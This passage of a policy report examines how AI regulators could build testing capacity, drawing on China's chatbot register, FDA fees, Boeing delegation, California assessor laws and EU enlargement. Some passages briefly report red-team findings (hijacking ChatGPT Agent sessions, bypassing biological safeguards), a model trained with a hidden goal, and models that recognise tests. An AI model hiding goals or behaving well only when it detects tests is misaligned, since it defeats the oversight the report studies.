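China has admitted newcomers much faster. Its rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and the first few services registered that month. The rules apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which covers most public chatbots. Providers have to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

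| Date | Services on the national register |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 |
| August 2024 | 188 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| December 2025 | 748 |
| February 2026 | 796 |
| April 2026 | 868 |

The figures up to 2024 come from Cui (2025), in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, and the 2025 total comes from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert (2026) gives the February count. The last row adds the 72 new services listed in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), on the assumption that none left the register.

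The regulator added 238 services in 2024 and 446 in 2025. It added 120 in the first four months of 2026, a slightly slower pace than in 2025. The slowdown may mean only that fewer companies applied.

Provincial offices do much of the work in China. *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide by lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners, explains that a company files its generative AI service with the provincial office and its algorithm with the central one (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026). China could therefore spread the applications across existing offices, and each office had to train only its own recruits. The FAA also has local offices, but it had trouble matching applicants to offices with spare staff.

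Local offices also handle a simpler procedure for applications that run on an already registered model. For example, a company that builds a homework helper on another company's registered chatbot doesn't need a new national filing. By the end of April, 530 applications had registered this way. ControlAI's proposal to approve low-risk applications automatically works similarly, since officials examine the underlying model once and rely on that examination for many applications.

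Standard tests also save regulators work. In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which requires a provider to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, such as political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The provider has to try at least 1,000 of them on the model, and at least 90% of the answers have to be acceptable. The provider can run the tests itself or hire someone to do it, so officials don't have to run them from scratch.

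It is hard to tell whether reviews became less thorough as the number of services grew, because the official totals count only the services that succeeded, and don't show how many failed or how long reviewers spent on them. If the number of reviewers had stayed the same from 2024 to 2025, each service would have received about half as much of their time. Reviewers may have become faster with practice, though, and the government may have hired more of them.

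Even a thorough review of this kind is shallower than the testing that frontier models need. A set of questions can show that a chatbot insults people or gives forbidden political answers, but to learn whether a model could spend several hours breaking into a bank's computers, testers have to build a realistic target and watch the model at work. The register also counts services rather than developers, so a small company's customer-service bot adds as much to the total as one of the country's most capable models.

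China's experience is therefore better evidence about registration than about licensing frontier developers. It suggests that a government can register hundreds of services within three years if it has local offices, agreed tests and companies that do most of the testing. A regulator elsewhere could use the same methods for less capable models and keep its few expert testers for frontier models.

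## Can fees, outside assessors and shared testing add capacity?

A regulator that can't train recruits fast enough can charge companies fees to pay for more staff, let outside assessors do some of the examining, or reuse tests that another government has run. Regulators of drugs, medical devices and aircraft have used such methods for decades, though some of the methods created new work for them.

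### Drug companies that pay for their reviewers

In the years before 1992, the FDA took about 31 months on average to approve a new drug, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992*. The wait used up patent protection, and a 1984 law had made it easier for generics to enter the market once a patent expired. The companies that developed new drugs therefore supported a law that would make them pay for faster reviews.

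The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge for each application, each factory and each drug on sale that had no generic version. The FDA could spend the fees only on reviewing drugs, and it accepted deadlines in return for them. For fiscal 1997 it aimed to finish standard reviews within 12 months, and for 2002 it promised to finish 90% of them within ten months. To keep the fees from replacing taxes, Congress let the FDA collect them only if it kept spending at least as much of its ordinary budget on reviews as before, adjusted for inflation.

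The FDA meets a deadline by giving the company an answer, which may be a list of faults to correct. If the agency misses the deadline, the drug stays off the market. OpenAI's blueprint would instead let a developer release its model if CAISI ran out of time.

GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002) gives figures for the first eight or nine years:

| | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reviewing drugs and biologics | 1,277 (1992) | 2,346 (2000) |
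| FDA staff doing everything else | 7,736 (1992) | 6,571 (2000) |
| Fees as a share of review spending | 7% (1993) | Nearly 50% (2001) |
| Median approval time, standard drugs | 27 months (1993) | 14 months (2001) |
| Median approval time, priority drugs | 21 months (1993) | 6 months (2001) |

Review staff rose by 84% and standard drugs reached patients about a year sooner. But the FDA as a whole had slightly fewer people in 2000 than in 1992, because it had cut more than 1,100 posts from its other work. FDA officials told GAO they made the cuts because they had to keep raising the ordinary budget for drug reviews to qualify for the fees, and because Congress had not funded about $250 million of compulsory pay rises. As a result, the FDA inspected fewer makers of medical devices.

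Reviewers were also under strain. The second version of the law, in 1997, added deadlines for answering companies' questions and holding meetings with them, and in fiscal 2001 companies asked for 1,471 meetings. Staff skipped training to keep up, and most kinds of FDA scientist left at higher rates than their counterparts in other federal health agencies. The money paid for more reviewers but did not remove the limit on how fast an agency can train and keep them.

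More reviews also ended without a final decision. Of the standard applications that were eventually approved, the FDA approved 54% in the first round of review in 1998, but only 37% by 2001. Both the agency and the industry accepted that the deadlines had contributed to the decline. A reviewer who found a problem late could meet the deadline by sending the company a letter about it, which started another round.

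Taxes might have sped up drug reviews as much as fees did. Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003) describes a study of 843 drugs that companies submitted between 1977 and 2000. Its lead author was Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*. The researchers compared approval times with the number of review staff in each year, and concluded that extra staff had made reviews faster, no matter who paid them. They also found no evidence that the most powerful companies got faster approvals.

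The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* puts the programme's staff at the equivalent of 5,153 full-time employees, about four times the number in 1992. Fees now cover 77% of the cost, and they rise automatically when the FDA expects more applications. But hiring can still lag behind the funding. The FDA's main drug centre had created four reviewer posts with this extra money and had filled one of them by the end of the year.

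Companies also have a say in the deadlines. The FDA and the industry negotiate the targets before each five-year renewal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs*, though other groups can comment. Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) notes that the current authority to charge fees expires on 30 September 2027. The FDA gets three-quarters of its review budget from these fees, so it can't easily let the negotiations fail.

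This dependence would be greater in AI because there are few companies to charge. If five frontier developers equally shared the $84 million a year that IFP thinks a full CAISI would cost, each would pay about $17 million. The largest developers could afford it, but if one left the market, the agency would lose a fifth of its budget. In the drug programme, companies paid an annual fee of about $400,000 on each of 2,781 products in fiscal 2025, so losing the fee for one product hardly matters.

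A flat fee would also be much harder on a start-up than on Google. The FDA waives the application fee, which was about $4.3 million in 2025, for a small company's first drug, and an AI regulator could do something similar. The regulator would do better to charge mainly for yearly supervision than for each model. The FDA's income from application fees fell 25% short of its estimate in fiscal 2024, and the agency could cope partly because most of its fee income comes from annual charges.

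### Approvals just before the deadline

Faster reviews may have led the FDA to approve more unsafe drugs. Of the drugs it approved between 1993 and 1996, 1.56% were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 5.34% of those it approved between 1997 and 2000. But GAO found a much smaller rise over a longer period, from 3.10% of drugs approved in the eight years before the law to 3.47% of those approved in the eight years after. The FDA objected that a handful of withdrawals could produce differences like these.

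Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) tested the deadlines more directly in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*. They found that the FDA's approvals bunched in the weeks before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at any other time, drugs approved in the last two months before their deadlines had about 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal and 4.4 times the odds of a later "black-box" warning, the most serious kind the FDA puts on a label.

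Safety withdrawals are rare, so the estimate of 5.5 is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). The drugs may also have differed from the start, since reviewers probably take longer over a drug that worries them. But the comparison group included drugs that took even longer, so this seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

FDA staff replied in the same journal that some of the data were wrong and that correcting them made the result no longer statistically significant. Carpenter and his colleagues stood by their conclusion. In 2012 Carpenter published a longer study with different co-authors, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, which again linked approvals just before the deadline to more safety problems. It suggested that deadlines cut short the discussion at the end of a review.

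Other economists who studied the law as a whole were more positive. Grabowski and Wang (2008) used reports of serious side effects and found no sign that faster reviews had increased them. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that quicker access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. Both sides could be right, because adding staff can safely shorten a review, but the same staff may still make worse decisions if they rush at the end.

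The deadline study gives reason to worry about any fixed time limit on AI testing, even one that doesn't release models automatically. A tester with two days left may drop the slowest test, which may also be the most informative. The extensions Khan suggests would help, and Congress could also require CAISI to publish a list of the tests it didn't finish. Philipson's estimate is harder to apply to AI, because a dangerous drug mostly harms the people who take it, while a dangerous AI model could harm people who have never used it. Nobody has comparable figures for the benefits of releasing a model a month earlier, either.

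### A shortage of certifiers

The EU leaves much of the checking of medical devices, such as pacemakers and hip implants, to private companies called notified bodies. National authorities approve these companies, and each manufacturer chooses and pays the one that checks its devices.

This arrangement failed badly with the French company Poly Implant Prothèse, which filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. Its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had inspected the company for years without discovering this. TÜV Rheinland said the company had deceived it, but a Paris appeal court found it negligent in 2021.

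Partly because of this scandal, the EU adopted a stricter Medical Device Regulation in 2017. Every notified body had to reapply for approval, and teams from several countries and the European Commission examined each applicant. Notified bodies also had to reassess many existing devices under the new rules, so the EU had increased the work and reduced the number of organisations allowed to do it.

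In January 2023 the Commission counted only 36 approved bodies. By October 2022 they had received 8,120 applications from manufacturers and issued 1,990 certificates. The Commission expected them to have issued about 7,000 by May 2024, when the last of more than 20,000 older certificates would expire. As a result, hospitals could have lost devices that nobody had found unsafe.

The EU responded by extending the deadline. In March 2023 it let manufacturers keep selling devices under old certificates until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, if they applied for a new certificate in time and met other conditions. It also postponed the rules for diagnostic tests twice, in 2022 and 2024. The stricter checks that followed the implant scandal therefore reached some devices more than a decade after it.

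The private certifiers added capacity, since the EU never had to employ thousands of device inspectors itself. But public officials had to approve the certifiers first, which took years. An AI regulator that relied on private assessors could face the same delay. The EU could extend existing certificates, but an AI model that has never been examined has no earlier approval to extend.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

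The FAA goes further and lets manufacturers' own employees do some of its work. About 1,500 Boeing employees belonged to a unit that could approve parts of an aircraft's design on the FAA's behalf. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff.

This saved the FAA a great deal of work on the 737 MAX. By November 2016 it had handed 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down when a single sensor indicated the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Faulty sensor readings activated it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

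The inspector general found that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and that key FAA certification engineers didn't know. A House committee found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS malfunction in a simulator, and that Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew this but did not report it. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees in that role, 39% of those who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

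The inquiries disagreed about how much to blame delegation. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded that delegation need not make aircraft less safe if the regulator stays involved enough. In this case, the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended the system more strongly and doubted that the FAA would have certified the MAX differently if it had done all the work itself.

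The panel's explanation seems the most useful for AI. The FAA chose which parts of the MAX to check itself, but it relied on Boeing to tell it what was new and risky. An AI regulator that lets a developer test its own models would also need enough experts to recognise which tests to repeat. If it delegates because it has no experts, it can't do this.

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in 2020. The FAA now has to approve the Boeing employees who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with them break the law. These protections take staff time, so delegation saves less time than before. Still, in September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some final safety certificates for individual aircraft, saying this would free its inspectors to watch the production line.

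### California's private AI assessors

California has started to set up a system of private assessors for AI through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates independent verification organisations, private bodies that the state recognises as competent to assess the risks of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text of the first law, which requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how organisations apply, what expertise they need, and when it can suspend them. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An assessor may accept payment from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result.

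No developer has to use one. The law states that an audit is not a condition of developing or releasing a model. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary and flexible. McNerney, who wrote the bill, said California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to.

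A developer might still volunteer for an audit to reassure customers or prepare for lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit that followed the state's standards, but the audit doesn't decide the case. So an incompetent audit can't fully protect the developer.

The law also gives the state a smaller role than legislators once planned. An earlier version, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have set up a state commission to write standards for assessing AI systems. Under the final law, each applicant proposes its own tests and measures, and the agency decides whether the applicant is good enough to approve. The state needs less expertise this way, but two approved assessors could test the same model differently and reach different conclusions.

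AB 1405 is stricter about who may do audits. From 1 January 2029, anyone who wants to sell or conduct an audit of whether an AI system's controls comply with state law must first register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors will pay an annual fee and must avoid relationships that could impair their independence. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register.

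The protection against conflicts of interest weakened as the bill went through the legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. According to the summary of the final law, they are barred from seeking or accepting a job there only during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a frontier developer could therefore write a favorable report and apply the next day, unless other rules prevent this.

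Registering the auditors also costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost between $5 million and $10 million a year. The upper figure equals CAISI's entire annual appropriation, and the money would pay for overseeing auditors rather than testing models.

The first outside auditors will also start work before California has set its criteria for them. Under the White House accord, leading developers are to hire auditors by the end of 2026. California's criteria for a competent assessor are due a year later, and its register of assessors a year after that. The state may then find it hard to reject auditors who have become the most experienced in the field.

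### Five developers, or hundreds of models?

Khan questions whether AI needs private assessors. She compares OpenAI's plan with FedRAMP, a US programme in which private companies check the security of cloud services before federal agencies use them. The government relies on private assessors for FedRAMP because it has too many services to check itself. Khan argues that government staff could do the AI assessments because there are only about five frontier developers, and that they might start sooner because they wouldn't have to wait for an industry of private assessors to be built and certified.

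Government assessors would also be more independent, since the developer wouldn't choose or pay them. They could work more easily with secret information about biological or nuclear weapons. Khan suggests that if Congress prefers private auditors, someone other than the developer should select them, and developers should have to change auditors regularly.

The number of developers is a poor guide to the amount of assessment work. A developer may train many versions of a model and use the most capable ones internally for months before releasing anything. OpenAI wants its proposed private assessors to examine these internal uses, along with security and progress towards AI that improves itself. If five developers each released four models a year, assessing every model once would take 20 assessments, while assessing every model at five stages would take 100.

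Khan accepts that the volume could grow and that a mix of public and private assessors would be reasonable, but she objects that OpenAI treats private assessment as the obvious choice. She also notes that there are hardly any qualified auditors, so public money would have to help create a supply. OpenAI wants CAISI to give grants to new assessment organisations, which would let CAISI influence the methods they develop.

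Private assessors can pay salaries closer to those at AI companies, and they can keep working if a government loses interest or removes its best officials, as happened at CAISI. But they would recruit from the same few experts as the government. If a private assessor hired ten of CAISI's testers at higher pay, the country would have no more testing capacity than before, and CAISI would be less able to check the assessor's work.

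Following the lesson of the 737 MAX, the government could sensibly keep the tests that require secret information or determine whether a model is too dangerous to release, and leave routine checks of security and record-keeping to private auditors. It would still need to repeat some of those checks, without announcing which ones in advance, to find out whether the auditors were doing them properly.

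### Evaluators inside the company

Outside assessors usually see a model late and briefly. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing evaluators from independent organisations inside frontier developers. Anthropic committed to doing so, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had promised the same for OpenAI.

Some other industries already have resident inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two at each nuclear power station. They can walk into the control room, notice what has changed since last week and ask the operators about it. The commission moves them to another site after at most seven years to stop them from becoming too friendly with the company.

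An embedded evaluator could see internal models, incident reports and arguments among engineers that a visiting tester would miss. The evaluator also wouldn't have to start a new examination for each version, which partly answers the objection about growing volume. As long as another organisation employs the evaluator, this approach avoids the central weakness of Boeing's arrangement.

But embedded evaluators use a lot of staff for each developer. Placing four people at each of five companies would take 20 experts, and those at the other four companies couldn't easily help if one company released three models in a month. The evaluators also depend on the company's permission if the arrangement is voluntary. A nuclear inspector has a legal right to enter the plant, and a government that wanted to rely on embedded evaluators would have to give them a similar right.

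### What testing bodies can share

Software is the simplest thing for governments to share. In 2024, UK AISI released Inspect, its program for running tests on AI models, which anyone can use for free. A new institute can therefore start writing tests without first building the software to run them.

Institutes can also divide up the work. In a 2025 exercise, members of an international network of AI institutes tested how well models' safeguards worked in ten languages. Japanese testers are better placed than British ones to judge whether a model's answer in Japanese is dangerous, and hiring experts in all ten languages would have cost any single institute more.

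Two teams that examine the same model may duplicate less work than expected. In September 2025 OpenAI described tests by both CAISI and UK AISI. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that could use a computer by itself. It combined them with another trick to take control of a user's session in about half of its attempts. UK AISI worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities. If one institute had relied on the other's results instead of running its own tests, OpenAI would have learned of fewer problems.

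Secrecy limits how much institutes can share. If they circulate test questions widely, the questions may end up in a model's training data and no longer work as a test. Readers could use a detailed report of a jailbreak to repeat it until the developer fixes the flaw. The NSA's test of hacking ability is classified, and even a close ally might receive only the score, which doesn't help it judge the test's quality. Developers also give institutes access under confidential agreements that may forbid sharing the findings.

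Differences in law also make shared testing harder. The EU AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if they have an agreement to protect it. UK AISI isn't a regulator, so it may not qualify. UK AISI's results can also be hard for the EU AI Office to use, because a developer that let UK AISI test a model voluntarily may not have agreed to their use as evidence for a fine. The US order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed another risk, because its limits on foreign users, as written, also applied to British testers.

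Drug regulators have shown that these problems can be solved, though slowly. American and European inspectors used to visit many of the same factories. The US and the EU agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections, but the plan for medicines never took full effect. They tried again in 2017. The FDA assessed each EU country's inspectors before accepting their reports, and finished the assessments in July 2019. By then, both sides had inspected factories for decades and had similar rules for what made a good factory. AI testers don't yet have such rules for models.

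### How much work can AI do?

Testers have already automated most of the standard questions they put to a model, and AI systems now do some of the more skilled work. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for testing how models behave in worrying situations. A tester describes a situation in a few sentences, then one AI model acts it out in a long conversation with the model under test and another scores the results. Anthropic used 111 of these descriptions to compare 14 models, and UK AISI used an early version of Petri when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5.

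Tools like this save the most time when a tester already knows what to look for, and do less well at open-ended investigation. Earlier in 2025, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden goal and asked four teams of researchers to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed; it could query the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data. Anthropic later gave a similar task to an AI investigator, which found the answer in 13% of attempts, or 42% when another program combined the findings of many investigators.

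These investigators will have improved since then, and an agency can run hundreds of them at once, but someone still has to decide which of their findings are real. A developer also built the tools and the test, so an agency that adopts them has the problem of relying on a developer's methods. If it uses a company's model to judge the same company's next model, it could miss a flaw that both models share.

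Models have also become harder to test. The International AI Safety Report (2026), which Yoshua Bengio led with more than 100 other experts, says it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use. A model that behaves well because it recognises an automatic test will score well however many times the test is run. When testers have to read through an agent's steps, as in Kapoor's flight-booking example, AI can save them time by flagging suspicious passages, but it can miss some.

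Better safeguards can also take more expert time to test. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, UK AISI compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a method that bypassed the first model's safeguards against biological misuse on a wide range of questions, and more than seven hours to find one for the second. That part of the examination therefore took roughly 40 times as much work.

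None of these studies measured how many staff an agency could do without. Automation seems likely to make it much cheaper to repeat a known test on a new version of a model, which would help with the many internal versions that worry OpenAI and Khan. It saves much less on inventing new tests, attacking strong safeguards or inspecting a company's security. An agency will still need people who can do this work to tell whether its automated tests are missing something.

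## What do international regimes show about admitting new members?

When a country applies to join an international organisation, the members have to decide whether it can follow the rules and whether the organisation can take in another member and still work properly. Debates about admitting new members, or accession, often treat these as one question, although the remedies differ. A country that can't follow the rules has to reform itself, while an organisation that can't cope with another member has to find staff or money, or change how it makes decisions.

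An AI regulator should also separate the question of whether a developer is fit for a license from the question of whether the regulator has the capacity to assess it. A start-up rejected for guarding its models badly can improve its security and apply again, but it can't fix a shortage of testers.

The European Union has the longest record of debate about whether an organisation is ready for new members. It grew from six members to 28 before the UK left, so researchers can check some of the predictions made in that debate.

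### The EU's capacity to absorb members

In June 1993 EU leaders agreed in Copenhagen that countries in Central and Eastern Europe could join once they had stable democratic institutions, the rule of law, protection of minorities, a market economy that could cope with competition, and the ability to take on the obligations of membership (European Council, 1993). The leaders said the Union's "capacity to absorb new members, while maintaining the momentum of European integration" was also an important consideration, though no applicant could achieve this by itself.

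They didn't explain how to measure this capacity, so a country could meet every other condition and still have to wait. OpenAI's blueprint leaves a similar gap because it doesn't define "sufficient."

The European Commission's *Enlargement Strategy and Main Challenges 2006* (2006) renamed the idea "integration capacity" and defined it as the EU's ability to admit countries at a particular time, or over a particular period, while still pursuing the aims of its treaties. This is closer to a limit on how fast the EU can grow than to a fixed limit on its size. The Commission divided integration capacity into three parts: whether EU institutions can still make decisions, whether common policies still work, and whether the budget can pay for them.

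The part about institutions was quite specific. The Nice Treaty, then in force, had rules for at most 27 members, and Bulgaria and Romania were about to fill the last two places. Before a 28th country could join, the EU had to decide how to allocate seats in the European Parliament and governments' votes. The Commission wanted this settled by the time the next applicant was likely to be ready. It mostly promised to estimate later how each accession would affect the EU's finances and policies.

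The European Parliament (2006) called the Commission's report an unsatisfactory answer and regretted that it had not analysed the problems in more depth. Some people, including some applicants, saw absorption capacity as a covert way of keeping new members out. According to Riccardi, in *European Council says EU “absorption capacity” is not a criterion*, government leaders therefore took care to call it a condition for future accessions and not a new criterion.

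Carnegie Endowment's *A Reluctant Magnet* (2023) argues that governments have cited absorption capacity to delay accessions they didn't want or to win concessions. When Charles de Gaulle vetoed British entry in the 1960s, he argued that the European Economic Community could not accommodate the British economy, but he was probably more worried about Britain's ties to the United States. An AI regulator that can refuse developers for lack of capacity could hide other motives in the same way. That would be harder if the regulator had to publish how many staff it had, what they were working on and how long the queue was.

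The Carnegie Endowment also doubts that anyone can neatly separate the applicant's readiness from the EU's. The average farm in Ukraine covers 1,000 hectares, compared with 16 in the EU, so paying Ukrainian farmers under the existing rules would overwhelm the farm budget. Admitting Montenegro would not cause this problem. Similarly, whether a regulator has capacity for another developer depends on the developer. It might be able to oversee one that releases a model every year but not one that releases a model every month.

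### Did enlargement cause deadlock?

The EU admitted ten countries in 2004, and Bulgaria and Romania in 2007, before it had finished preparing its institutions for them. It had made modest changes beforehand, but voters in France and the Netherlands rejected the constitution that was supposed to make the remaining ones.

Many people expected the EU's eastern enlargement to cause deadlock. Toshkov (2017), in *The impact of the Eastern enlargement on the decision-making capacity*, explains why. Suppose every government must agree to a new pollution limit, and the existing members want cuts of between 20% and 40%. A new member that wants 30% makes no difference, but one that wants no cut at all can block the law. The danger therefore comes more from members with unusual preferences than from the number of members, although large groups may also find it harder to talk.

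Toshkov first counted the laws that member governments adopted, alone or with the European Parliament. Regulations apply directly across the EU, while directives require each country to pass its own law.

| Five years from 1 July | Regulations | Directives | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 1,275 | 247 | 856 |
| 1999 | 827 | 276 | 1,131 |
| 2004 | 854 | 220 | 1,340 |
| 2009 | 876 | 206 | 1,815 |

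The large fall in regulations came before the new members joined. The number of directives fell by about a fifth afterwards, but the total rose from 2,234 in the last period before enlargement to 2,897 a decade later. The Commission also issued far fewer detailed rules of its own over the same years. That fall is hard to attribute to disagreement between governments, and Toshkov notes that the Lisbon Treaty changed how the Commission makes such rules.

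He then found that governments and the Parliament adopted within two years more than 60% of the directives proposed after May 2004, compared with slightly under half of those proposed in the ten years before. This was probably partly because the two sides had started to strike deals earlier in the process.

The new members were also a weak bloc. Using an expert survey of governments' positions, Toshkov found 115 issues on which at least seven of the 12 had a recorded view. They broadly agreed with each other on 79 of them, but got a result close to what they wanted only about half the time. In 28 cases they agreed on keeping the law roughly as it was, but the EU changed it anyway in 15. In records of votes from 2007 to 2015, they formed a separate group only on the environment, and the UK dissented most often.

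These results make a general breakdown very unlikely, but they can't show that enlargement did no harm. Toshkov counted laws but could not weigh their importance. The Commission may also have stopped proposing laws that it expected the new members to block, and those would not appear in his figures. He accepts that nobody can separate the effect of enlargement from the other reforms of the period. His data are also of little use for judging the few areas in which a single government has a veto, which cause the most concern today.

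Börzel, Dimitrova and Schimmelfennig (2017) summarise a larger set of studies. They distinguish the EU's ability to prepare outsiders for membership from its ability to keep working once they have joined, and find strong evidence for both. MAXCAP's *Consolidating and Revitalizing Enlargement* (2016), a policy brief from the same project, adds that the eastern members complied with EU law better on average than the older ones, and attributes this to habits they formed while trying to join. The EU funded the project, which also included Toshkov's work, so these findings do not independently confirm each other.

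Enlargement may even have increased the EU's capacity. Nugent (2015), in *Enlargements and Their Impact on EU Governance and Decision-Making*, argues that every round except the first made decision-making more efficient by prompting changes to the treaties and other rules. But the Carnegie Endowment attributes most of the big reforms to other pressures, and finds no regular order in which the EU admits members and reforms its institutions.

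A new EU member gets a vote, but a developer licensed by a national AI regulator has no say over later applications. The fear of deadlock, and the evidence against it, therefore apply mainly to an international AI body in which countries vote. The EU's worries about staff, money and policies are closer to those of a national regulator.

### Reform first, or join in stages?

The argument started again after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By August 2025 ten countries were candidates or potential candidates for EU membership, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Some governments want the EU to reduce the use of vetoes before it admits anyone. ECFR's *Accelerate the accessions* reports that they fear paralysis, and Hungary's obstruction of Ukraine's application showed that a single member can hold up a decision.

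The EU itself has been slow to prepare for new members. In 2023, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised a review of its policies. The Commission was due to publish its paper on EU reforms in November 2025, but postponed it because defence and the next budget seemed more urgent, according to The New Union Post (2025). The paper appeared on 6 October 2026. By then, applicants had spent three years working on their own reforms.

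The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* reports that the Commission concluded the EU could admit more members under its existing treaties, and found that both the EU and the candidates needed more administrative capacity. Costs varied greatly between candidates. A senior official quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *Everything you need to know about EU's first step* (2026) put the cost of admitting Montenegro at one euro per person per year and called Ukraine "a very different animal".

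The Commission also wants candidates to take part in some EU policies before they become members, which it calls gradual integration. Бабель's *Єврокомісія ухвалила пакет змін до правил* lists energy, transport, digital policy, AI, security and defence among the possible areas. The EU could withdraw the benefits from a country that stopped meeting the conditions. Interfax-Ukraine's *European Commission adopts documents on EU preparation for future enlargement* reports that participation is meant to strengthen candidates' administrations, including their regulators, before they join.

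ECFR objects that candidates could get stuck with partial membership, because governments that consider it good enough may never offer full membership. Enlargement Commissioner Marta Kos insists that gradual integration is part of accession and not a replacement for it. The Commission has also published target dates. Global Times' *EU sets out accession roadmaps, urges Ukraine to accelerate reforms* reports that Albania aims to finish negotiations in 2027, Moldova in early 2028 and Ukraine by the end of 2028.

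An AI regulator could admit developers in stages too. A newcomer might start by reporting accidents and letting officials inspect its security, then submit its models for testing when testers become available. Without a date for the next stage, it could stay only partly supervised for years, as the British crypto companies did.

The EU has found it harder to influence countries after admitting them. Bulgaria and Romania joined with unfinished court reforms, which the EU continued to monitor. MAXCAP found that the monitoring helped protect reforms already made but otherwise had limited effect. In *Assessing EU enlargement capacity*, Dimitrova and Schimmelfennig say the lack of credible political conditions on existing members is one of the EU's main weaknesses. The Commission now proposes a safeguard that would last for 15 years after a country joins and could, in the worst cases, suspend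 the country's vote. A licensing regulator is in a stronger position because it can attach conditions to a licence and withdraw the licence later. But withdrawing a licence from a company with hundreds of millions of users would be difficult politically, so the regulator still has the most influence before it grants one.

### A start date for European bank supervisors

Most of the EU's commitments on enlargement have no deadline, but it set one when it created a common banking supervisor. A law of October 2013 made the European Central Bank (ECB) responsible for supervising the euro area's largest banks from 4 November 2014. National supervisors kept that role until then.

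The ECB spent that year recruiting roughly 1,000 people and examining 130 banks. It could already demand information from the banks but could not yet give them supervisory orders. More than 6,000 people worked on the examination, most of them from national authorities and private firms. They checked whether the banks had valued their loans properly, then estimated how the banks would cope with a recession. The ECB reported in October 2014 that the banks had overvalued their assets by €48 billion. Twenty-five banks had been short of capital at the end of 2013, by €25 billion in total, and 12 of them had already raised enough to cover their shortfalls.

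The law let the ECB postpone the start if it lacked staff or was otherwise unready, and required it to report on its progress every three months. Because the ECB would start on time unless it formally decided to wait, supporters of a delay would have had to defend it in public. OpenAI's blueprint sets no such start date for CAISI.

The ECB started on time without all the staff it needed. In 2016 the European Court of Auditors found that it had set its original staffing levels without a detailed analysis of the work. ECB staff led only about 12% of on-site inspections of the largest banks, and national supervisors did most of the rest. The ECB also left about 3,500 smaller banks under direct national supervision. It was able to meet the date because it could borrow experienced people from supervisors that had existed for decades, whereas an AI regulator has only a few young testing institutes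 to borrow from.

EU countries outside the euro can ask to join the ECB's system of bank supervision, as Bulgaria and Croatia did. The ECB checked each country's banks and its laws, since the national supervisor had to be able to carry out ECB instructions. In 2019 it found that two of the six Bulgarian banks it examined needed more capital. In 2020 it examined five Croatian banks and found no shortfall. Both countries joined in October 2020, after the two Bulgarian banks had taken steps to address their shortfalls. By then the ECB had six years of experience and only a few new banks to absorb.

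An entry examination can go out of date quickly. Spain's Banco Popular passed one in 2014, and the ECB declared the bank failing or likely to fail in June 2017. An AI developer could change far more in three years than a bank does, so an entry examination can't replace tests of the developer's later models.

### Airlines that pay for a weak regulator

Since 1992, the FAA has dealt with foreign airlines partly by rating their home countries' regulators against the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. It checks whether each regulator has adequate laws, enough qualified inspectors, and a working system for licensing airlines and fixing safety problems.

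The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives a country a Category 1 rating if its aviation regulator meets international safety standards. If the country falls to Category 2, its airlines can usually keep their existing flights to the US but can't add new ones, and US airlines can't sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight codes. The FAA downgraded India in January 2014, partly because the Indian regulator had too few full-time inspectors. India hired more and regained its Category 1 rating in April 2015. Mexico was in Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023, and Thailand from December 2015 to April 2025.

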